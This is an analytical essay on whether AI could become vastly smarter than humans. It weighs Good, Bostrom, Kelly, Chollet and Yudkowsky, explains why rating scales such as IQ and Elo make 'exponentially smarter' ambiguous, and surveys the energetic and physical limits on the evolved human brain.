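# Can AI Become Exponentially Smarter Than Humans? Evolved Human Intelligence and the Limits of Intelligence

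## The claim and where it comes from

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and many of them expect that machines, once they match people, will go on to far surpass them. Sceptics think this expectation has little support, and they usually make three claims together. The no-evidence claim is that nobody has evidence for systems exponentially smarter than people. The specialisation claim is that human intelligence evolved to fit one animal's way of life, so it was never a fully general ability that an engineer could simply increase. The ceiling claim is that intelligence has an upper limit, perhaps close to the human level.

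Most people in this debate use "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn and to solve problems. General intelligence is that ability across a wide range of tasks, though people disagree about how wide the range must be. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. The ceiling of a task is the best performance any system could reach on it, and headroom is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, since even a careful child can play it perfectly. There is a lot of headroom in multiplying twenty-digit numbers quickly, because computers do it much faster than any person can.

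### Good's machine and Bostrom's scale

The expectation of superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". His argument assumes a machine that already far surpasses people. It doesn't settle whether such a machine can exist or how many rounds of improvement would follow before the process hit a limit, and sceptics raise both questions.

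The best-known modern treatment of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly says Bostrom presents intelligence as a single line, with a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end. It is easy to imagine such a line continuing past the genius. A forum essay, *How Smart Are Humans?*, lays out the reasoning that often goes with this picture, then sketches a scenario in which it fails. The reasoning is that people build computers and send things into space while other animals don't, so the range of possible intelligence must be wide, and it would be surprising if humans happened to be at the very top of it.

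Another forum post, *why do people think humans are stupid*, gives a reason for the surprise. Slightly less intelligent hominids lived for millions of years without founding a civilisation, so the species that finally did is probably near the minimum intelligence needed. This is a decent reason to doubt that humans are at the upper limit of intelligence, but it doesn't show how high that limit is.

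Bostrom also distinguished three ways a mind could be "super", summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do things other animals can't.

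According to the guide, Bostrom accepts that nobody knows how smart a biological or synthetic mind could get, but he is confident that synthetic minds can go much further. His reasons are mostly about engineering. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster, no skull limits their number, and their makers can copy and edit the software. These figures describe components, which make a fast thinker only if they run suitable software.

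The distinction between the three forms matters for the ceiling claim because a limit on the quality of thought would not limit its speed or the number of thinkers. Adding thinkers helps less than increasing speed. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

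### Kelly's five counter-claims

Kelly organises his essay around five assumptions that he thinks believers in superhuman AI make without evidence. He counters each with a claim of his own that he thinks has more evidence.

| Assumption Kelly rejects | His counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning |
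| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain any emulation of human thinking in other media |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

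Kelly argues that intelligence is specialised, and that human intelligence occupies one corner of the space of possible minds because evolution shaped it over millions of years to keep one species alive on one planet. Squirrels, for example, remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He also cites the engineering maxim that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that did everything would do each thing worse than a specialist. He compares minds to physical machines, which as a class can run faster, lift more and cut better than any human. Yet two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

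The observation is good, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. A factory owner doesn't need one machine that does everything. Similarly, a collection of specialist AI systems under common direction could outperform people at everything without including a generalist, and most of what people hope or fear from superintelligence would still follow.

Kelly's argument about silicon starts from the standard result that any universal computer can run any computation another can, given unlimited time and memory. Because real machines have limited time and memory, he infers that a mind running on silicon would think differently from one running in living tissue. The only way to get very human-like thought, he argues, is to build something very like a brain, which he says would cost more than having a child. The argument, if correct, shows that silicon minds will be strange but leaves open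 how good they will be, and Kelly himself considers the strangeness their main asset.

He argues that reason is presumably finite because temperature, space, time and speed all are, as far as science knows. He then asks why we assume that the limit is far above us. "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But the limit on speed, one of his own examples, is far above human performance. Light travels about 300 million metres in a second, some 25 million times as far as the 12 metres or so that a top sprinter covers. We therefore can't infer where humans fall on a quantity's range just from knowing that it is finite.

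Kelly's last counter-claim concerns what a superintelligence could achieve. He coins the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back. Cells metabolise at their own pace, so experiments on ageing take months or years, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This seems right, and it would slow any mind down. It bears on how fast a very smart system could change the world, though, and hardly at all on whether there could be such a system. (He also says that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, which is a matter for measurement.)

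Kelly hedges more than his title suggests. He says that he could be wrong, and that some kind of AI singularity is possible, though highly unlikely. He also lists about two dozen kinds of mind that might exceed ours in some respect. These include a mind like a human one but faster, which is Bostrom's speed superintelligence, and a mind that can create a greater mind, which then creates a still greater one, which is more or less Good's machine. He thinks such minds are possible but improbable, and that "smarter than us" describes them poorly.

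### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

In the same year, François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, criticized a narrower idea, Good's chain of self-improving machines, in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

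Chollet's central thought is that a brain is one component of a larger system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Improve the brain alone and you get about as much as you would from speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and changing nothing else. He asks what would happen to a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus on the sea floor. It would probably not survive many days, he thinks, because it comes with built-in expectations of grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes in a moving head. Children who grow up in the wild, outside human culture, never acquire language or other human behaviour. An octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus, and ours, in a phrase that Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) also quotes, is "specialized in the problem of being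 human". (He cites the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about averages over all possible problems, in support.)

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky concedes that the part of the brain that controls movement may be as narrow as Chollet says. But he argues that people given a console and an octopus-like robot would learn to drive it, just as they learned to fly aeroplanes, which nobody's ancestors did. Human abilities even carried over to the Moon. He also responds to the example of children raised in the wild. A species tends to acquire genes that rely on whatever its environment always supplies. Human infants always had other humans around, so selection didn't favor a mind that could do without them, and we can't infer that such a mind is impossible.

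I think the exchange leaves Chollet with a true but rather modest claim, that every mind needs input from outside. We can't tell from octopuses or feral children how much input a mind needs, or how quickly a machine could absorb it from the written record.

Chollet's evidence about exceptional people is more direct. If brains were what mattered, he argues, people with extreme IQs would solve problems on a different scale from everyone else, and they don't. In the passages that Mind Matters reprints, he says there is no evidence that people with an IQ of 170 have more impact in their field than people with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and few of the roughly 50,000 living people at 170 or above will do anything a tenth as significant as James Watson's work on DNA. But the sample is narrow. Yudkowsky replies that all humans share nearly the same brain design,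 and that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than his neighbour's or ten thousand times faster. Similarly, the smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but nobody could have inferred from this that no human would reach the Moon.

Chollet also observes that no single human brain, out of billions, has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own. No one person could design an airliner alone either, yet large organisations build them. Chollet accepts the parallel. In a passage that the MIRI reply quotes, he writes that "civilization as a whole" will create superhuman AI, over a long time and with the help of books, computers and science. But he denies that the resulting machines could then improve rapidly by themselves. In his view, civilisation is already a self-improving system, and bottlenecks elsewhere keep its progress roughly linear.

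The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains an individual's influence, but disagrees that scientific progress is linear. He says science accelerates because each advance supplies tools for the next. Yudkowsky points to the growth of world GDP, though he broadly grants that recent scientific progress has been linear and blames human bureaucracy for it. These arguments are about pace, so a reader could agree with Chollet throughout and still expect machines to become far smarter than people, but later and more gradually than Good imagined.

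### What the sceptic needs

The ceiling claim does not follow from the specialisation claim. If human intelligence is as specialised as Kelly and Chollet say, we should expect plenty of room for improvement on tasks our ancestors never faced, such as higher mathematics or programming. The MIRI reply applies this to AI research itself, because natural selection never fitted humans for building AI, while engineers could design a machine to do it. Machines could be far better than narrow human minds, whether they were general or just narrow in more useful areas.

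A limit on intelligence also doesn't have to be low. Yudkowsky's name for the mistake of assuming otherwise is "bounded, therefore harmless". His example is a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit. For the objection to work, the sceptic has to say where the limit is.

Chollet has since offered an argument that the ceiling on intelligence is nearby, which Kelly never does. In a later post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet treats intelligence as a conversion ratio, or how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. Such a ratio has a best possible value. On this view, raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and a ball that is already quite round can improve only a little. Chollet accepts that machines will have more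 speed and memory, but says people can mostly get those from external tools. Towell answers that the human ball is round only in the directions that evolution tested. A notebook can store five hundred variables, but a person still has to relate them a few at a time. He thinks this is why biologists struggled for decades to work out protein structures until the AI system AlphaFold predicted them.

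Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that once language and culture let humans live in very large groups, natural selection stopped favouring greater intelligence, and that the same would happen to any evolved species anywhere. Even if he is right, his argument limits only what natural selection can produce. Extending it to machines requires assuming that whatever stopped evolution will also stop engineers, who already make things evolution never produced, such as steel frames and wheels.

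Unlike the other two claims, the no-evidence claim by itself supports suspending judgement. Kelly asks what evidence shows that humans are not the limit, but one can equally ask what evidence shows that they are. And if "smarter than humans" has no meaning, as he argues, then "humans are at the maximum" can't have much either. Kelly made the no-evidence claim in 2017, and relevant evidence may have appeared since.

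Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates the question of how much more capable than humans AI could become from the question of how easily it could get there. Sceptics often conflate the two. Bottlenecks, slow experiments and dependence on culture concern the second question. A sceptic who wants only to deny a sudden intelligence explosion can rely on them without taking a position on how capable AI could eventually become.

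The stronger conclusion, that AI cannot become vastly smarter than people, requires much stronger assumptions. The ceiling must lie near the human level on most of the tasks that matter, and it must apply to machines as well as brains. Greater speed and greater numbers must not make up the difference. An appeal to specialisation can't replace any of these assumptions, and it fits poorly with the idea that humans are already close to the best possible. A sceptic who claims only that nobody has shown such systems to be possible needs neither the ceiling nor specialisation, but that position holds only while the evidence is missing.

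## What "exponentially smarter" could mean

In everyday speech, "exponentially" often means "very much". In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. Kelly uses the mathematical sense when he asks for evidence that AI doubles in power at some regular interval. In 2017 he could find none, and the experts he asked told him they had no metric for intelligence. The lack of a metric is the more serious problem, because without one nobody could tell whether intelligence had doubled.

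### Scales with a zero and scales without

The claim that one mind is a thousand times smarter than another is a claim about a ratio. Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero, where none of the quantity is left, and equal units, so that a step of one means the same amount anywhere on the scale. Length has both, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank whether they are measured in metres or inches. Celsius has equal units, but its zero is just the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

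IQ scores support even fewer comparisons than Celsius temperatures do. Test makers give puzzles to a large sample of people and fit the results to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of the population. This procedure doesn't establish a point of zero intelligence, so an IQ of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. It also doesn't show that the step from 100 to 115 is the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145.

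The IQ scale also can't measure how far an AI exceeds the smartest human. If IQs followed the bell curve exactly, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A machine that beat everyone on the test would rank above that person, but there would be nobody higher to compare it with, so "an AI with an IQ of 1,000" has no clear meaning.

If we have only a ranking, any numbers that keep the order fit the facts equally well. Suppose five AI systems appear in successive years, each better than the last. If we label them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, progress looks linear. With the labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 it looks exponential, and with 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375 it seems to be approaching a limit.

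When Kelly asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress, Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and algorithmic complexity than the last. Kelly concluded that only the effort grows exponentially, while the output rises one level at a time. But levels have no natural size. If each level let a system solve ten times as many problems as the last, the same steady rise in levels would be exponential growth in problems solved. Neither description is wrong, but we can't tell from either how much smarter the systems are getting.

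In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter shows that changing the scale can make bounded progress look unbounded. He imagines a world that consists only of chess, gives perfect play an intelligence of 1, and supposes that at time t (with t below 1) the best program has intelligence t. On this scale, progress is steady and stops at 1. The same programs can also be scored as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score. A program at 0.9 then gets 10, a program at 0.99 gets 100, and the score goes to infinity as play approaches perfection, even though each program makes the same moves as before.

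Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity that probably comes with no real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than one at t. But he allows that a tiny advantage might decide who survives among near-perfect competitors, and then the stretched scale would describe the consequences better. Intuition can't easily settle which scale is right, so it helps to tie the numbers to real events, as chess players did.

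### What a chess rating measures

The rating system that most chess organisations use is named after Arpad Elo, who devised it around 1960. It predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. The opponent's expected score is whatever remains of the one point. Dividing the first player's expected score by the opponent's gives 10^(d/400), which is the odds between them. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means odds of 100 to 1. (These are odds in points. Between strong players, much of the weaker side's share comes from draws.)

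| Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |

The formula uses only the rating difference d. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no predictions, so the zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. But a given difference has the same meaning anywhere on the scale. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and roughly every 120 points doubles them.

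If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 60 rating points a year, its rating rises in a straight line. Its odds against that opponent double every two years, reaching 1,000 to 1 after twenty years, which is exponential growth in Kelly's sense. Its expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.999 over the same period, with more than four fifths of that gain in the first seven years. The same progress is therefore linear, exponential or flattening out, depending on which column of the table we use. Hutter's stretched scale also has a practical meaning here, because applying 1/(1 − I) to the expected score gives the odds plus one.

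A small improvement can be described in equally different ways. Stockfish, an open-source program, has dominated computer chess for several years. Its developers released version 19 in September 2026 and reported a gain of up to 44 rating points over version 18. By the formula, a 44-point gain means an expected score of 0.56, or odds of about 1.3 to 1. In the same announcement, they reported that the new version wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. In a game pair, the programs play the same opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. The new version can therefore be accurately described as about 1.3 times as good as the old one or more than three times as good, depending on the measure.

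### The best engines and the best human

Magnus Carlsen was the top-rated human chess player in December 2026, at 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The usual reference for chess programs, or engines, is CCRL, a volunteer group that plays them against each other. In November 2026, Stockfish was rated about 3650 on its main list, which uses games that allow 15 minutes for 40 moves.

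Subtracting Carlsen's rating from Stockfish's doesn't reliably measure how much better Stockfish is, because the result depends on which CCRL list the engine's rating comes from. The gap of 846 points would give Stockfish odds of about 130 to 1. But *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 3829 for Chess324, a variant that shuffles some of the pieces at the start, and at 4093 for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the whole back row. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from those figures would give odds of about 365 to 1 and 1,670 to 1.

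A rating describes a player relative to others in the same pool, and Carlsen earned his against people while Stockfish earned its against engines. The formula doesn't fix a zero, so all the ratings in a pool can drift up or down together unnoticed. Only games between the pools can put their ratings on a common scale, and the best humans and engines now hardly ever play each other on equal terms. Even if they did, odds of 1,000 to 1 would be very hard to measure, because Carlsen could expect to score only about a tenth of a point in a hundred games.

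Chess engines are clearly much stronger than the best human players, but we can't say whether the right factor is a hundred or several thousand. In 2014 Stockfish gave Nakamura, then the world's fifth-highest rated player, the white pieces and an extra pawn for two games, and still won that half of the match 1.5 to 0.5. The engine has improved a great deal since.

### Games with a ceiling

The odds of winning can't keep multiplying for ever in a game that has a perfect strategy. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly. Hutter points out that in a world made only of this game, there would be no intelligence explosion however fast computers became, because no behaviour is more intelligent than the optimal strategy.

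Checkers is a more complex example. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta proved, after computations spread over 18 years, that perfect play from the normal starting position is a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, so this was not obvious in advance. Their program Chinook can no longer lose, and no future system, however intelligent, can improve on that. Marion Tinsley, the long-time world champion, was already close to this limit, losing only a handful of serious games in four decades. The best human checkers player therefore had very little room to improve, which is what sceptics suspect about intelligence in general.

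Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game and pick the best. No existing computer can do that, so engines can get closer to perfect play, but nobody can prove that one has reached it. Most experts believe that perfect chess is also a draw, and the results of strong engines fit this belief. In 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, matched its program AlphaZero against Stockfish 8, and 72 of the 100 games from the normal starting position were draws. Organisers of engine tournaments now usually start games from openings that favour one side, because otherwise few games would be decisive.

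Draws remain common in large tests of chess engines. *Diary STC rating list*, by the chess programmer Ed Schröder, reports a January 2026 test in which a new version of Stockfish drew 16,705 of 27,000 fast games against other engines, or 62%. Against Reckless, its closest rival in the test, Stockfish played 3,000 games, winning 670, losing 256 and drawing the other 69%. It won more than twice as often as it lost, but the draws kept its lead to only about 50 rating points.

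Ratings near a ceiling can hide differences in skill. If two players always draw, the formula gives them equal ratings, even if one understands the game far better and the other knows just enough to avoid losing. A flattening rating curve could therefore mean that the players have stopped improving, or that improvement no longer changes the results. Harder openings, or faster games with more mistakes, can make the difference between the same two engines show up in the results again.

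Go is the best-known example of how quickly a program can improve. In 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Its rating rose rapidly for roughly the first day and a half and then levelled off. A larger network that trained for 40 days reached a much higher rating, so the first network had not reached the limit of Go skill. A program can therefore pass through the whole range of human ability in days, at least in a game with fixed rules and a winner that can be determined immediately. These results don't show how much better than human play perfect Go would be.

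### The objection that intelligence has no single dimension

Everything so far concerns one game at a time. Kelly thinks the problem arises when we try to combine many abilities into a single measure. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a cat and a blue whale. He says nobody has the measurements to do this; we have only separate metrics for many kinds of cognition. We don't even have a way to decide whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747.

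The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give this thought a more careful form. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. To turn that into a single number, someone would have to divide all possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, score a system on every type and add up the results. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56. Another model, about equally plausible, would give it a very different score, and nothing about intelligence itself tells us which to prefer. They add that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence needs a vertical axis on which all intelligences have a place, and on their view no such axis exists. (The formal measure of intelligence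 that Hutter favours does set weights for all computable environments, and a later section examines it.)

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that AI will be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with occasional errors that hardly any human would make. They expect this unevenness to last as long as machines and brains have different architectures. They conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it, and that a high IQ test score doesn't show that a system has it.

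Even within a single game, one rating per player can't always show who would beat whom. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against one of the best Go programs by using a trick that another program had discovered. The program would beat any professional, and professionals would beat Pelrine, but Pelrine beat the program. Ratings can't represent this circle because they assume that a player who is better than the professionals is also better than anyone the professionals would beat. Elo ratings work well in practice because such circles are rare, but that depends on the players and isn't guaranteed.

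One reply to the objection doesn't need an overall score. If system A does better than system B on every task on the list, A comes out ahead however we weight the tasks, so rival models give the same ranking. "Smarter than" can be meaningful for some pairs of minds even if it isn't for all of them. We can rank a person against a worm even though nobody can rank a parrot against an octopus. Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to accepting this when they write that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric, since a comparison that holds so widely isn't arbitrary.

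The weakness of this reply is its list of tasks. If the list includes every conceivable task, even humans don't beat squirrels, which are better at finding acorns. People who use the reply therefore restrict the list to tasks that matter, and which tasks matter depends on the question. Someone worried about employment can list the tasks employers pay for, and someone worried about war can list the tasks that win wars. These lists reflect human interests, but so do the questions. Kelly himself predicts that no single machine will beat people at everything. Since that prediction relies on such comparisons and could turn out false, he can hardly also hold that they are meaningless.

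A second reply is that abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904 and that researchers have repeatedly found since. If abilities were really separate, someone's score on one test would do little to predict their score on another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks that human abilities are largely separate, but most of the test data contradict him on this point. Similarly, AI models that score higher on mathematics benchmarks usually also score higher on programming and science questions, which is why researchers can combine the results into summary scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

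I think this reply only half succeeds. A correlation may not hold outside the group in which it was measured. People who are good at mental arithmetic tend to be good at reading, but a pocket calculator is superb at arithmetic and can't read. Similarly, a summary score can rank language models against one another because they have similar designs and their developers improve them in similar ways. It can't place people on the same scale, because they have a different pattern of strengths, and it leaves out abilities that the benchmarks don't cover, such as handling objects. Even a perfect correlation would only let us rank systems. Without a zero point on the scale, we couldn't calculate how many times smarter one system is than another.

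### Four readings that people can check

Without a task and a unit, "exponentially smarter" therefore has no definite meaning, and a sceptic is right to reject it. The phrase can have at least four narrower meanings.

"Exponentially smarter" could mean that a system's odds of winning are multiplied. In chess, "a thousand times better" can mean a lead of 1,200 rating points over another player in the same pool, which implies odds of about 1,000 to 1. The same method works wherever two sides compete and someone can judge the winner. AI companies already use it to compare chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The multiple depends on the opponent, and it stops growing once no better play is possible.

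It might also have multiplied speed. Time has a true zero and equal units, so "a thousand times faster" has a clear meaning. When the Stockfish developers released version 11 in 2020, they estimated that on a four-core processor it would play on par with the human champion even if he had a thousand times as much thinking time. If he had two hours for his moves, the engine would need about seven seconds. This doesn't mean that a person with a thousand times longer to think would match the engine at full strength, because people get tired and run out of new ideas about a position.

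Hutter doubts that speed counts as intelligence. If two programs give the same answers, it isn't clear that the faster one is smarter, and if a mind and its whole world sped up together, nobody inside would notice. But if only the mind speeds up, it can think longer before each event, which should improve its decisions until it runs short of information to think about. The difference between faster and smarter may not matter much to a person competing with such a mind in real time.

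The length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, can also multiply. Researchers call this length the system's time horizon and state it for a given success rate, usually 50%. Hours have a zero and equal units, so a ten-hour horizon is ten times as long as a one-hour horizon. It's less clear that difficulty grows in proportion, because some long tasks are just many short ones in a row, while others require keeping a whole plan in mind.

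On the last reading, a system might do things that no human could do given any amount of time, so its advantage would not be a multiple of human ability. This is what Bostrom meant by quality superintelligence. Hutter remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not simply faster, even if we can't say exactly what the difference is. A dog with a thousand years to study a chess problem would not solve it. Search engines and calculators already do things no unaided person can, such as storing the text of billions of web pages, so tasks that need only memory or fast arithmetic easily satisfy this reading. A meaningful test would use tasks that capable people have worked on for years, with computers to help them, without success.

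## What limited the evolution of the human brain

Natural selection favours increases in a useful trait only until more of it would reduce an organism's reproductive success. That level is the trait's adaptive optimum, and it depends on the organism's body and environment. Longer legs may make an antelope faster, for example, but beyond some length they break too easily or take too much food to grow. If the specialisation claim is right, human intelligence should be near such an optimum, and the drawbacks of further increases must have outweighed the benefits. Biologists have measured some of the drawbacks of a large brain quite well, but they agree much less about the benefits that led it to evolve.

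### The cost of feeding a brain

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, and 65% in newborns, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. An adult who burns 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest uses about 300 of them on the brain, which is about 15 watts, or roughly the power of a bright LED bulb.

Estimates of how much power the brain uses vary. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, estimates that maintaining brain tissue takes 313 megajoules per kilogram per year, or about 13 watts for a 1.3-kilogram brain. *First Bites*, a paper on infant feeding, gives 600 kilocalories a day, or about 29 watts, and puts the brain's share at 25% of resting energy use. If both of those figures were right, an adult would burn 2,400 kilocalories a day at rest,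 which is more like the total for an active day, so the lower estimates are easier to believe. By González-Forero's figures, a kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue.

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that a smaller gut let our ancestors support a larger brain. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and richer food needs less digesting, so a better diet would have left more energy for the brain. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* amends this hypothesis, arguing that the number of neurons, rather than brain size itself, limits brain evolution. A brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, and the human brain has about ten times as many as a rodent brain of the same size would have.

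If every neuron uses about the same amount of energy, an animal's diet limits how many it can have. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated this limit for primates in 2012. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* describes their model, in which the calories an animal gets per hour of feeding rise with its body mass to the power 0.526. Its body's energy needs rise faster, with mass to the power of about 0.75. The hours it must feed therefore rise with mass to the power 0.224, the difference between the two. An animal ten times as heavy has to feed for about 1.7 times as long, even if it has no more neurons. Because the length of the day limits feeding time, a primate on raw food can't have both a very large body and a very large number of neurons.

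Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons in their brains, which use about 9% of their calories, and they forage for up to eight hours a day. Humans have 86 billion neurons. *First Bites* reports that we would have to feed for 12 hours a day on a raw diet like an ape's, but we spend about one. Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking made the difference, because it makes food much easier to digest. She dates cooking to around 1.5 million years ago, when she thinks our ancestors' brains were growing from perhaps 40 billion to 60 billion neurons.

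*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* rejects that explanation. The exponent of 0.526 comes from ten primate species that live mostly on fruit and other plants, so it doesn't account for the meat and fat that early humans probably added to their diet. But under either explanation, primates that get more calories per hour can support more neurons. The energy limit on our ancestors' brains therefore rose substantially without any improvement in the neurons themselves.

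The tightest limit on the human brain may be the energy a mother can provide early in her offspring's development. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* compares this hypothesis with the expensive-tissue hypothesis and the hypothesis that an animal's own metabolism directly limits its brain. None of the three holds across mammals in general, but the maternal one fits apes and humans well.

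Many textbooks treat the birth canal as the main limit on brain size. On this view, upright walking favours narrow hips but a large-headed baby needs wide ones, so human births are difficult and babies are born helpless. This is now disputed. In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that pregnancy ends when the fetus needs about as much energy as the mother's metabolism can supply, and that slightly wider hips would hardly make walking less efficient. Even if the traditional account is correct, the birth canal limits only the size of the head at birth. The human brain more than triples in size afterwards, so a small newborn brain doesn't rule out a larger adult one.

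### Four ways to build a better brain

The brain would still face limits if food were unlimited. In *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the Scientific American article, the science writer Douglas Fox (2011) considers four changes that might make a brain more powerful: more neurons, more connections between them, faster signals and denser packing. He argues that, because of physics, each change has drawbacks that grow the further it is taken.

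In most mammals, larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, so signals have further to travel. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but the cow isn't any smarter. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60% more neurons. At that rate, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Primates mostly avoid this problem because their neurons stay small, so doubling brain mass roughly doubles the number of neurons. But each extra neuron still needs energy and gives off heat. Heat is harder to remove from a larger brain because a brain twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface area.

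More connections take up more room. If every neuron were linked directly to every other, a brain with a hundred times as many neurons would need about ten thousand times as many links. Large brains instead group neurons into dense local modules with few long-distance links between them. Even so, wiring takes up a growing share of the brain's volume as brains get bigger. For example, if the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, grew fast enough to keep them equally well connected, it would push them so far apart that the longer distance would cancel the benefit.

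Cutting the long-distance links would save energy, but it also seems to reduce mental ability. Fox describes a 2009 experiment in which the neuroscientist Edward Bullmore and his collaborators tested working memory in 29 healthy people and recorded magnetic signals from their scalps. The people with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas remembered best. The sample was small, and a correlation can't establish causation, but other imaging studies have linked shorter paths between brain areas with higher IQ.

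Signals travel faster along thicker axons, the long fibres that carry them from one neuron to another. But doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed by only about 40%. Making signals ten times as fast would require an axon roughly a hundred times as wide, which would use a hundred times the energy. Thicker axons also push neurons apart, so signals have further to travel.

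Packing neurons more densely requires thinner axons, which are more vulnerable to random noise. An axon transmits a signal by opening ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through its membrane. These channels are so small that the random jostling of molecules can open them by accident. This hardly matters in a thick axon, where a signal requires many channels to open together. But in a very thin axon, a single accidental opening can set off the rest, making the axon fire without an incoming signal. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but the neuron would have to use more energy to open them.

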